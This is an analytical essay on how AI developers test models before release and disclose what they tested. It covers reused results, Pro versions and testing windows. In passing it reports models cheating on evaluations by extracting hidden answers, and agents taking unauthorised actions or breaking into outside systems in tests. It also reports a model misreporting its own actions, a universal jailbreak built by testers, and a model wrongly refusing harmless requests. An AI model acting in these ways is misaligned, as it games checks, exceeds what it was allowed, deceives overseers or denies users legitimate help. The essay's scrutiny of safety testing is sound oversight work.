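The worry that a public list of gaps would help attackers applies mainly to tests of safeguards. If a system card states that nobody tested the biology safeguards against requests spread over several conversations, an attacker would know what to try first. Developers have less reason to hide gaps in tests of ability, because learning that nobody measured a model's knowledge of chemistry doesn't help an attacker get past a filter. Anthropic reserves the right to cut from its public Risk Reports "information that could be exploited to cause harm".

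The usual reply is that a developer can disclose a gap by naming only its category. It could state in the model's card that it ran out of time to finish one of six planned tests of its biology safeguards, and that a government institute has the details. This would help an attacker very little, because the company's framework already lists biology as a concern and attackers can probe the safeguards themselves once the model is on sale. Once the developer has closed the gap, it can publish the details, as software companies often do after fixing a security flaw.

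Anthropic treats its own redactions in much the same way. Since July 2026 its policy has required it to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report, and it aims to give a brief reason, often a very general one. Outside reviewers see almost everything and comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable. But the company has to arrange such a review only if the trust that oversees it requests one, or if a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions.

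Categories can also be too broad to be useful. "Some cybersecurity testing was incomplete" could mean that one of thirty tests was missing or that twenty-nine were. Readers need to know at least how many tests were missing and why, and this information would not normally help an attacker.

### A reason that others can check

Under the proportionate-testing view, a developer may skip a test because nothing relevant has changed, but it must say so, and other people must be able to check whether that is true. Brundage asked for little more than this for o3-pro.

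Nobody can check a reason like "the results would barely differ". A developer could give a better one by naming the earlier results it relies on, describing what has changed in the model, and explaining how staff measured the effect. For o3-pro, OpenAI could have rerun a few of its hardest biology and hacking tests and reported how far the extra computing power raised the scores. The developer should also state when its reason would stop applying. OpenAI already documents the foreseeable conditions under which its grounds for accepting a model's risks "may no longer hold", and it could publish those conditions.

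A result carried forward from an earlier model is a prediction that the new model would score about the same, and an outside group with access can test that prediction without rerunning everything. Suppose a developer carries forward 20 results, and four of them are no longer true of the new model. If the outside group reruns five of the 20 at random, it has a 72% chance of including at least one of the four. The chance falls to 25% if only one result is out of date, so a spot check is much better at detecting careless use of old results than at finding a single bad one. The outside group has to choose which five to rerun, because a developer could choose the ones it was surest of.

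Reasons like these narrow the gap between the two camps. A developer could give one explanation for 20 old results and still list all 20 in a coverage table, which would add only a few lines. The camps disagree most about tests that the developer ran but didn't use. Under a safety case, staff may leave out a result if no step of the argument relies on it. Supporters of full accounting reply that staff have already seen the result when they decide what the argument relies on.

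## Whether results from an earlier model hold for a later one

How far readers can trust an old result depends on what has changed since the developer obtained it. Developers apply old results to a later model in three situations. The tested model may be an earlier checkpoint of the released one. It may have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but use less computing power for each answer. Or it may be a different model, usually a larger related model that the developer considers more capable. Each situation requires its own assumption, and some of these assumptions have much better evidence than others.

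### An earlier checkpoint of the same model

In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its system card relied largely on tests of a near-final checkpoint, which OpenAI judged still applied to the released model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, had drafted a review before he noticed this. His larger complaint was that o1 did implausibly badly on many of OpenAI's danger tests. He doubted that the scores measured what even the earlier checkpoint could do, and he found METR's results, which he presumed came from the final model, more worrying. If a test underestimates a checkpoint and the final model is stronger still, applying the result to the final model underestimates it even more.

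Relying on results from an earlier model assumes that the last stretch of training added no dangerous ability. That is usually plausible, because late changes tend to be small, but readers need to know which results depend on it. OpenAI made this much clearer a few weeks later in its *o3-mini System Card* (January 2025), which lists two checkpoints with the same base model and explains that the launched one had small improvements from further training. Only the results from red-teaming and two persuasion tests involving people came from the earlier checkpoint. Reusing these was a sensible way to save effort, because tests that need people are slow to repeat.

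OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers new ChatGPT versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, but all its cybersecurity results come from near-final checkpoints. OpenAI's reason was that it had since added no new training "designed to advance cyber capabilities". That describes the company's intent, but training for another purpose, such as better programming, can also make a model better at hacking. OpenAI could have checked for this by running the same hacking test on the checkpoint and the final model, but it published no such comparison.

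OpenAI ran three new biology tests on two versions of GPT-6 Astra, a standard one and a helpful-only one, and their scores differed. The standard version was better at predicting how mutations affect a human protein called SHP2, scoring 0.40 against 0.35. The helpful-only version was better at predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells, scoring 0.45 against 0.42, and at forecasting the evolution of a virus that infects bacteria. For each test, OpenAI compared the better score with the danger threshold. A company that carries forward a result from a single checkpoint doesn't have that protection, but it can say whether that result probably overstates or understates the later model's abilities, as Anthropic did for its biology results on Mythos 5.1.

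Outside evaluators often depend on the developer to tell them what they are testing. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for one of several checkpoints, the one SecureBio understood to be the representative launch candidate. For the earlier GPT-5.5, SecureBio tested two checkpoints between 2 and 9 April 2026. OpenAI disclosed that both differed slightly from the released model, and that SecureBio planned to rerun its tests on the released model and report any differences "as needed". A rerun is the most direct way to check whether the earlier results hold, but if SecureBio publishes nothing further, readers won't know whether it found no difference or never did the rerun.

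Sometimes the later training is more substantial, as with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biologists made by training GPT-5.5 further. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) omits results from outside biology on the grounds that the model's other capabilities are comparable to GPT-5.5's and that it received the same safety training. Someone presumably measured those capabilities to compare them, so some of the missing results may well exist. A coverage table would have to show whether OpenAI carried GPT-5.5's results forward or tested the new model and left the results out.

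OpenAI also skipped two kinds of danger test for the August update to GPT-5.6. It didn't test whether the models could automate AI research, because GPT-5.6 Sol performed much like the July version on "several intelligence evaluations", which it didn't name. In biology, it skipped a test of predicting which altered virus shells will assemble and package properly. The models had already scored below the threshold on the other two tests for the highest danger level, and OpenAI goes by the majority of the three, so the skipped test could not have changed the result.

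This reasoning is valid under the rule and needs no assumption about the July model. But the skipped test was the one on which the July model had come closest to the threshold, scoring 0.529 against 0.600. On the other two, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6% against a threshold of 30% and 13.7% against a threshold of 90%. Four weeks later OpenAI announced that it was retiring the two tests it had relied on, partly because they were flawed, and kept the one it had skipped.

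### The same weights with more computing power

OpenAI sells slower, more expensive "Pro" versions of its main models. A Pro version has the same weights as the ordinary one but works through a problem several times at once, which OpenAI calls parallel test-time compute. Outsiders believe that software around the model then picks the best attempt.

In August 2025, two months after Brundage's complaint about o3-pro, OpenAI explained its testing decisions for GPT-5 Pro. It considered the ordinary model's results "strong proxies" for Pro's and reran only the biology tests. In biology, the ordinary model was close to "High", OpenAI's second-highest danger level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Pro's extra computing power might have pushed it over that threshold. This is broadly a good rule, because it requires a new test where a small error would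 matter most.

The next Pro models attracted less comment until March 2026, when two safety researchers pointed out that they could find no published safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro or GPT-5.4 Pro. They had meant to run LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, on the ordinary GPT-5.2, but ran it on Pro by mistake and spent $6,000. Pro did much better than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, it did about as well without tools as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did with them (78.3%). The researchers then looked for OpenAI's safety results to compare with theirs and found none.

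OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro with the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which introduces only the ordinary model. Two researchers thought Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. They also thought it was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, mostly because of OpenAI's safeguards.

The researchers soon had to correct their post. Readers told them that OpenAI had done the same since o3-pro, that other people had already objected, and that Pro was probably the ordinary model with extra software around it. The researchers accepted all three points but still recommended that a small outside team test such models soon after release. The correction doesn't affect their LAB-Bench result. If anything, it makes the result more relevant, because it suggests that extra computing power alone can produce a noticeable gain in biology.

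OpenAI's practice can be reasonably defended on the grounds that anyone can ask the ordinary model a question many times and keep the best answer, so the danger tests should already allow for this. If the ordinary model is safe even when used this way, Pro adds little risk. This defence works only if testers gave the ordinary model a comparable amount of computing power. OpenAI did give GPT-5.5 a large computing budget when testing whether it could break into well-protected software, so those results are a better guide to Pro than results from a quick quiz would be.

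The benefit of extra attempts depends on whether anyone can recognise a good one. If a model succeeds at a task 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. A hacker can take full advantage of this by trying each exploit to see whether it opens the system. A novice with eight sets of laboratory instructions may need weeks to find out which of them works.

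Measurements of GPT-5.5 fit this pattern. OpenAI's system card for the model includes GPT-5.5 Pro's biochemistry scores and the UK AI Security Institute's results on hacking. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) compares six settings of the model on office work.

| Test | Less computing power | More computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry | GPT-5.5: 32.3% | GPT-5.5 Pro: 39.3% |
| Questions on office documents | GPT-5.5, lightest setting: 59.1% | GPT-5.5 Pro, extended setting: 63.1% |
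| Expert hacking tasks | GPT-5.5, one attempt: 66.7% | GPT-5.5, at least one success in five attempts: 90.5% |

The gain on the office questions is small, and the extended Pro setting took almost seven times as long per answer as the lightest one. The gain in hacking is much larger. If the attempts were independent, five of them would have succeeded at least once on 99.6% of tasks. The actual share was lower, so some tasks were probably beyond the model no matter how often it tried.

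By April 2026 OpenAI had turned its exception for GPT-5 Pro into a general policy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tests Pro separately where the Pro setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. On a test of the practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' 80%, while OpenAI reported 81.67% for Pro. The test has 60 questions, so Pro beat the experts' score by a single answer, which could easily be luck. Relying on GPT-5.5's result would still have wrongly placed Pro below the experts on this test, but it would have made no practical difference, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology.

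OpenAI had also decided in advance that a 30% jump on the biochemistry test would call for further investigation. It measured GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.4 Thinking in percentage points, which put Pro's gain of 8.3 points far below the threshold. Relative to GPT-5.4 Thinking's score of 31.0%, however, the same gain is 27%, which is close to the threshold. Setting a threshold in advance is valuable, but the developer has to say whether it refers to percentage points or to a proportion of the earlier model's score.

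*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review of the GPT-5 card, proposes that OpenAI instead run its danger tests only on Pro, except where a test involves time pressure. This is attractive because if Pro stays below a danger line, the ordinary model almost certainly does too, whereas a low score for the ordinary model proves less about Pro. However, Pro takes longer on every question. OpenAI could save time by using Pro only on tests where the ordinary model comes close to a line, and by skipping tests where the ordinary model has already reached the top of the scale, as it did with one set of hacking challenges for GPT-5.5 Pro.

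### A smaller or older sibling

OpenAI did not test GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its GPT-6 family, for "Critical" biological danger, the highest level, because it scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests for the "High" level. OpenAI had reasoned similarly about hacking two months earlier in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to produce a critical exploit against well-protected software, and the company applied that finding to two smaller models because they did worse on simpler hacking tests. Google DeepMind and Anthropic rely on similar comparisons when they decide that a later model isn't different enough to need a new assessment.

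All of these decisions assume that easier tests rank models in the same order as harder ones. For hacking, OpenAI's figures support this well. Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna ranked in that order on three tests, scoring 100%, 81.7% and 43.4% on the first, 85.4%, 66.3% and 34.2% on the second, and 31.5%, 5.5% and 0% on the third. In the August update to GPT-5.6, Luna failed both simulated network attacks that Sol failed, and three more.

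The biology results are less orderly. The table gives scores for three of the four High tests and all four Critical tests. Astra's scores in brackets count refusals as successes.

| Test | Danger line | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (High) | 31% | 55.5% | 55.8% (63.1%) | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| ProtocolQA, errors in lab protocols (High) | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% (45.4%) | 44.4% | 34.9% |
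| TroubleshootingBench (High) | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% (63.5%) | 45.3% | 38.6% |
| Virus shell packaging (Critical) | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 | Not run |
| SHP2 protein prediction (Critical) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 | Not run |
| Coronavirus cell entry (Critical) | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 | Not run |
| Virus evolution (Critical; lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 | Not run |

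GPT-6 Sol beat Astra on ProtocolQA, the easier test, by 44.4% to 41.4%, but trailed it on SHP2 by 0.273 to 0.40. The different order may come from refusals rather than from ProtocolQA being easier. Astra refuses more biology questions than earlier models did, and each refusal lowers its score. If refusals count as successes, Astra gets 45.4% on ProtocolQA, ahead of GPT-6 Sol.

The two Sols make a better comparison. GPT-6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the three High tests in the table and only 0.9 points better on the third, yet it did slightly better on two of the four Critical tests. Each of the three larger models came first on at least one Critical test. Smaller models sometimes do best on the easier tests too. In July, OpenAI found that the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra did best in its family on the fourth High test, which covers unwritten practical knowledge, once refusals counted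 as successes. In August, the still smaller GPT-5.6 Luna beat Sol on the same measure.

So how models rank on one biology test is a poor guide to how they will rank on the next. OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-6 Luna is still probably right, because none of the three larger models came near the danger thresholds. To reach one, Luna would have to beat the best of them by more than the gap between the best and the worst. On SHP2, for example, that gap is 0.127, and the best model is 0.20 short of the threshold. The same holds for the other three Critical tests. This argument is stronger than the one OpenAI gave, and it uses only figures from OpenAI's cards.

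Refusals could also undermine the exemption, because a model that refuses more questions scores lower on the High tests and so looks weaker than it is. Luna wrongly refused about 4% of harmless biology requests in one of OpenAI's tests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI notes that some of Luna's good safety scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse. Counting refusals as successes added between 4 and 27 points to Astra's scores on the High tests. If Luna's published scores don't already count refusals as successes, and the same corrections apply to Luna as to Astra, Luna would overtake GPT-5.6 Sol's published scores on virology and TroubleshootingBench and lose its exemption. OpenAI gives only one score per test for Luna, rather than scores with and without the adjustment, so readers can't tell whether correcting for refusals would end the exemption.

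The argument from a stronger sibling also works only for ability, because a model's tendencies don't follow its size or skill. In one test, models found a message board on which other agents seemed to be suggesting unauthorised actions. GPT-6 Sol took such an action in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, while the stronger Astra and the weaker Luna never did. Safeguards vary too. Astra resisted 97.3% of one set of attempts to extract high-risk biological help, and Luna resisted 73.8%. OpenAI ran both tests on Luna, as it needed to. But it left Luna out of its tests of whether a model can control its own written reasoning, and the only reason it gave was that it had done so in previous cards.

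### How much margin an old score needs

A developer can use an earlier model's test score in place of a new one if the score is far enough below the danger threshold. The margin needed depends on how precise the earlier score was and how much the later model might differ.

Suppose a test has 150 questions, its danger line is 50%, and the old model scored 40%. That score has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 150), or 4 points. Suppose also that the developer has tested many pairs of successive models on similar material and found that the newer model's true ability was 2 points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points in the change. The best guess for the new model is then 42%, with an overall uncertainty of √(4² + 3²), or 5 points.

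If the developer will accept a 5% risk that the new model is really above the line, and errors follow a bell curve, the old score needs a margin of

*m* = *d* + 1.645 √(*e*² + *s*²)

where *d* is the expected change, *e* the standard error of the old score, and *s* the standard deviation of the change. Here the margin is 2 + 1.645 × 5, or 10.2 points. The old score is only 10 points below the line, so it just fails and the developer should run the test again.

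The required margin depends on the situation. In the next table, the 7-point gain for the Pro version is roughly GPT-5.5 Pro's gain in biochemistry, and the other changes are invented.

| What the developer relies on | Expected change | Standard deviation of change | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new test of the released model | 0 | 0 | 6.6 points |
| A near-final checkpoint | 0 | 1 | 6.8 points |
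| The previous release | +2 | 3 | 10.2 points |
| The ordinary version, for a Pro version | +7 | 3 | 15.2 points |
| A stronger sibling | −5 | 8 | 9.7 points |

With these numbers, a result from a near-final checkpoint is almost as good as a new one, because the last changes to the model matter much less than the luck of which questions are on the test. A result from the sibling needs a much larger margin, even though the developer expects the new model to be 5 points weaker, because it is uncertain how the two models differ. A better test of the old model hardly reduces that uncertainty. With 600 questions instead of 150, the margin would fall to 3.7 points for the checkpoint but would still be 8.6 for the sibling.

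Reusing the same result across several releases is even riskier. If each release changes the score by 2 points on average with a standard deviation of 3, and the changes are independent, the margin grows from 10.2 points after one release to 19.9 after four. A developer that has reused a result several times therefore needs to say when it last ran the test.

The formula depends on how much test results usually change from one model to the next, and a developer can estimate that only from cases in which it tested both models. A developer that always carries results forward never gathers the evidence that would justify doing so. This is a good reason to keep rerunning a few tests even when nobody expects a surprise.

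### What a report must state

A developer that applies an earlier model's result to a later one has to explain what has changed, identify the exact version it tested, give the old score and the danger threshold, and publish at least one measurement of both models under the same conditions. Reporting only that the old model was below the threshold isn't enough, because the threshold can change. OpenAI set its threshold for predicting whether proteins will bind at 50% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and at 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

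GPT-6 Luna's exemption is one of the better-explained cases, and it still leaves several questions open.

| What readers need | What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|
| The exact model that produced the old result | GPT-5.6 Sol, without saying whether it meant the July or the August version |
| The old results and danger lines | Scores and lines for all four Critical tests |
| Scores for both models on the same linking tests | Four scores for Luna; the July card gives exact figures for Sol on three of them, from a time when the virology test had 350 questions instead of 322 |
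| How the scores treat refusals | No adjusted scores for Luna |
| What changed between the two models | Only that Luna used the same types of data and training as Astra |
| What would end the exemption | Nothing specific to Luna |

OpenAI could settle most of this question by running one Critical test on Luna. Virus shell packaging would be a natural choice because it is the test on which related models came closest to the Critical threshold. The task is to predict 1,100 scores that OpenAI already has, so scoring can be automated. The main expense would probably be making a helpful-only version of Luna, which OpenAI would need if the ordinary version refused the task.

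## How much testing time matters and whether it is disclosed

Testing the right version of a model helps little if the testers run out of time, because some problems turn up only after weeks of trying. A system card can list a test as completed without showing whether it took an afternoon or a month.

### From six months to a few days

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it launched the model in March 2023. Press reports usually put the testing itself at six months. Testers presumably spent part of that time deciding what to test, since no company had released a model like it before.

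Outside testers began working on GPT-4o in early March 2024, ten weeks before its launch on 13 May. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its own safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. Both accounts can be true, because the ten weeks refer to outsiders trying successive snapshots of the model and the week refers to the company's formal assessment. A single figure for "testing time" could therefore mean either. The outside testers continued until late June, and nothing they found in the six weeks after launch could have affected the decision to release the model.

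In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, a story Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised the same week. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), the newspaper's sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. They blamed competition, including from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some testers had less than a week with the newest models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one of them telling the paper that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less". The Financial Times also reported that testers had found some worrying abilities in GPT-4 only after two months.

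The sources complained about the kind of testing as well as its length. To find out how dangerous a model could become, testers can train it further on specialised material such as virology papers, which takes custom data, outside experts and a lot of time. OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, weaker models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The o3-mini safety report, for instance, gave such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. If the claim is right, a shorter schedule had led OpenAI to drop the slowest tests altogether, which would weaken safety testing more than running every test a little faster.

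OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required the extra training, and that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models. In these replies, OpenAI did not dispute that some testers had only days. It argued that days could be enough, but to judge that, an outsider would need to know which tests the company had automated and which it had dropped.

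### What outside evaluators have reported

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, a few days after the Financial Times story. According to its system card, METR's work "spanned 15 days", so not every tester had less than a week. METR's own report gives the length as "only three weeks". The two figures would agree if the 15 days were working days, but the card doesn't specify this. METR added that it had tried only simple software around the model and expected better scores with more effort. TechCrunch reported these remarks, and Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reproduces them.

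*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the access windows that developers and evaluators had made public. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen checked only some of it, though most entries quote a system card or an evaluator's report. The next table combines part of that list with later cases.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Time reported |
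|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; first access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
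| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

The table includes only evaluations whose length was published, so it can't show what is normal in the industry. The times in it haven't shrunk steadily since GPT-4. METR had about a week with GPT-4.5 and three weeks with GPT-5 six months later. The shortest times are from 2026, but they come from different evaluators, who may have had less to do.

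Evaluators may also spend only part of their time with a model testing it. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the American government's testing body, CAISI, had a one-week window that included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming". For Claude Opus 4.6, which launched on 5 February 2026, Apollo Research received one checkpoint on 24 January and another two days later. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card.

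The most detailed public record of an access window is METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was the final one. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

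METR collected nearly all the results in its report after the warning, so for the draft it had about two days with a model it could rely on. Describing the evaluation as "two weeks" long would be accurate but misleading. METR did use the earlier days with the first checkpoint to find seven faulty tasks in its test set. But it did not manage a fully fair comparison between its own test software and OpenAI's, and it read the model's private reasoning for only a small sample of runs.

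METR could reach a conclusion this quickly partly because it had already assessed GPT-5 in more depth, so it mainly asked whether the new model was a modest step beyond GPT-5. It also relied on written assurances from OpenAI that it didn't verify, including one that nobody had deliberately suppressed the relevant abilities.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later contains no such log. METR (2026) lists the access it received, which included the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw reasoning, but gives no dates. METR also didn't get a measurement it trusted. It tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often, for example by extracting hidden source code with the expected answer, that the estimate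 depended on how METR counted the cheating. The estimate was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

More days would have helped with this only if METR had used them to write tasks that were harder to cheat on. METR also thinks that no test before release can answer some questions, such as whether a model has stopped misbehaving or has learned to hide it. Outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to know. METR's recent work partly reflects this view. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two broader risk assessment exercises in 2026, from February to March and from August to October, and proposes studying incidents inside the companies.

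The UK AI Security Institute's work on GPT-5.5 shows a different problem with short testing windows. The Decoder reported that the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a configuration issue prevented the institute from verifying that the final version worked.

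Six hours was enough to find the flaw, but the institute couldn't finish checking the repair. If developers set the access window to fit only the first round of testing, testers have no time to check repairs. A coverage table would need separate lines for the original test and the retest, because a single entry marked "completed" would suggest that both were finished.

### Time bands and levels of access

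*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common vocabulary for developers and evaluators. It separates three things a developer can give an outside evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. It divides time into roughly four bands.

| Time before release | What an evaluator can usually do |
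|---|---|
| None | Test only the public product, after any harm could have begun |
| Less than a week | Look for obvious weaknesses with existing tools |
| One to three weeks | Much the same, with rough estimates of ability but little chance to redesign or repeat tests |
| 20 working days or more | Design tests for the particular model, fix faults and rerun tests for more reliable results |

The last band matches the period that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. Of the windows in the earlier table, only GPT-5's could have been that long. There were exactly 20 weekdays from METR's first access on 10 July 2025 to the day before the release. However, METR had sent its preliminary results by 1 August, and nobody has published whether its access continued after that.

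The paper then combines the three elements into levels. At Access Level 1, evaluators can question the model and read its answers and reasoning, including from versions without safeguards, but they get little information about how the developer built it. At Level 2, they can also train the model further and see the probabilities it assigns to possible words. Level 3 gives them access to the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues suggest Level 1 for minor updates and Level 3 for large jumps in ability, when the release decision depends on the results.

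All three levels, even the one for minor updates, include at least 20 working days. Supporters of proportionate testing would surely object to that. The paper also isn't entirely consistent about it. It describes Level 1 evaluators as lacking the time to design their own tests or repeat failed ones, but elsewhere it says 20 days should allow this.

Evaluators may be able to trade one kind of access for another, up to a point. An evaluator who sees the probabilities behind each answer needs fewer samples for a precise result, so deeper access can partly make up for a short testing window. Extra documents are less useful when evaluators don't have time to read them. But a longer window ties up the developer's staff and may delay the release, and the model can change so much in 20 working days that the results are for a different version from the one released.

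### A simple model of the search

A longer testing window improves the chance of finding a problem. Suppose testers take 60 days on average to find a certain dangerous ability, roughly as long as testers took to find some of GPT-4's, and are equally likely to find it on any day. The chance that they find it within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/60).

The last column of the table gives the chance that the model has the problem if the testers find nothing, for a reader who put that chance at 50% before testing.

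| Days of testing | Chance of finding the problem | Remaining chance after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 48% |
| 15 | 22% | 44% |
| 28 | 37% | 39% |
| 60 | 63% | 27% |
| 180 | 95% | 5% |

Five days of testing that find no dangerous ability should hardly change a reader's view of whether the model has one, while 180 such days should change it a great deal. A system card that reports "no dangerous ability found" without the number of days leaves out most of what the reader needs to judge the result.

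This model treats testing as a search by people who might find something at any moment, so it doesn't fit automated tests. If a fixed set of questions takes two hours to run, another month of testing with it adds nothing. Heidecke's defence is strongest for tests like this. Some automated tests are slow, though. Astra needed 29 hours to produce its first working browser exploit, and a team that wants to repeat a run of that length several times needs at least a week unless it can run the attempts in parallel.

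More testers can also make up for fewer days. Twelve people working for five days provide 60 days of testing and have a 63% chance of success, if they work independently and don't all try the same things. But some of the work takes just as long with more people. If setting up access and fixing software takes the first three days, each tester has two useful days left and the chance falls to 33%. Losing three days from a 180-day window would make almost no difference.

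The 60-day average can also combine problems that take very different amounts of time to find. If half of all problems take one day to find on average and the other half take 119, the overall average is still 60 days. But testers would find a randomly chosen problem within five days 52% of the time, instead of 8%, and within 180 days 89% of the time, instead of 95%. Under these assumptions, a short test is much more effective than the simple formula predicts, and a long one is slightly less effective. Testers also learn very little about the slow problems from finding the easy ones quickly.

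The rate depends on both the testers' skill and the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Suppose an expert needs six hours on average to jailbreak one model and 40 times as long, or 240 hours, to jailbreak another. In a 40-hour week, the expert would almost certainly jailbreak the first but would have only about a 15% chance of jailbreaking the second. As safeguards improve, a week of failed attacks becomes weaker evidence that no attack exists. A team that lacks the right method may never find a problem, however long it tests.

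So a developer can't use the formula to work out how many days of testing are enough. It's more useful as a warning that a clean result means little when the search was short and mostly done by hand.

### Releases that OpenAI held back

Critics of short tests often assume that the launch date always wins. Two events in 2026 count against that, both at OpenAI.

On 1 September, two days before it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over "the past several weeks" to strengthen and test its protections. It had also paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after its agents broke into outside systems during a hacking test. It held back certain larger runs, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

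Some of the tests from this period seem to have needed more time than a short window allows. OpenAI worried that an existing set of hacking tasks might have leaked into Astra's training data, so staff built a new set from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public between June and August. They also designed a test around the incident, with bait meant to draw a model into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

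However, OpenAI didn't say how long the release was delayed, or how much of that time went to testing rather than building safeguards. It also described a new wave of red-teaming as still in progress two days before launch. Apollo Research still had only three days, so the extra weeks evidently didn't give every outside evaluator more time.

OpenAI had planned to release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October and to add it to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations,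 one of whether it stayed within what users had authorised and the other of whether it reported its own actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

This is good evidence that test results can stop a release at OpenAI, even one with a planned date. It is weaker evidence about how much testing time matters. OpenAI could compare the two models on these evaluations, so the tests probably existed already, and repeating them can be quick. That supports the company's case for automation, at least for problems that already have tests. Readers may never learn how long staff tested GPT-6.1 Astra, because developers publish system cards when they release a model.

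A developer can also gain testing time by releasing a model in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 started on 26 June 2026 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, at the US government's request. The full system card followed on 9 July. Outside evaluators could in principle have used those 13 days to finish tests or check fixes while few people had access to the model.

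### What a report should state

A report could cover testing time in a few lines for each evaluator. The next table lists what those lines should contain and shows whether METR's two reports include it.

| What to state | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | 4 November to 14 November 2025, when METR sent its draft | Not given |
| Working days | Not given, but the dates span nine weekdays | Not given |
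| Checkpoint | An early one, then the final one, with the date of the warning about a bug | The final one and a "railfree" version |
| Tests left unfinished | A fair comparison of test software; a full reading of the model's reasoning | METR started its time-horizon test but got no robust result |
| Whether findings came before the release decision | Draft sent five days before METR published; date of decision not given | Not given |

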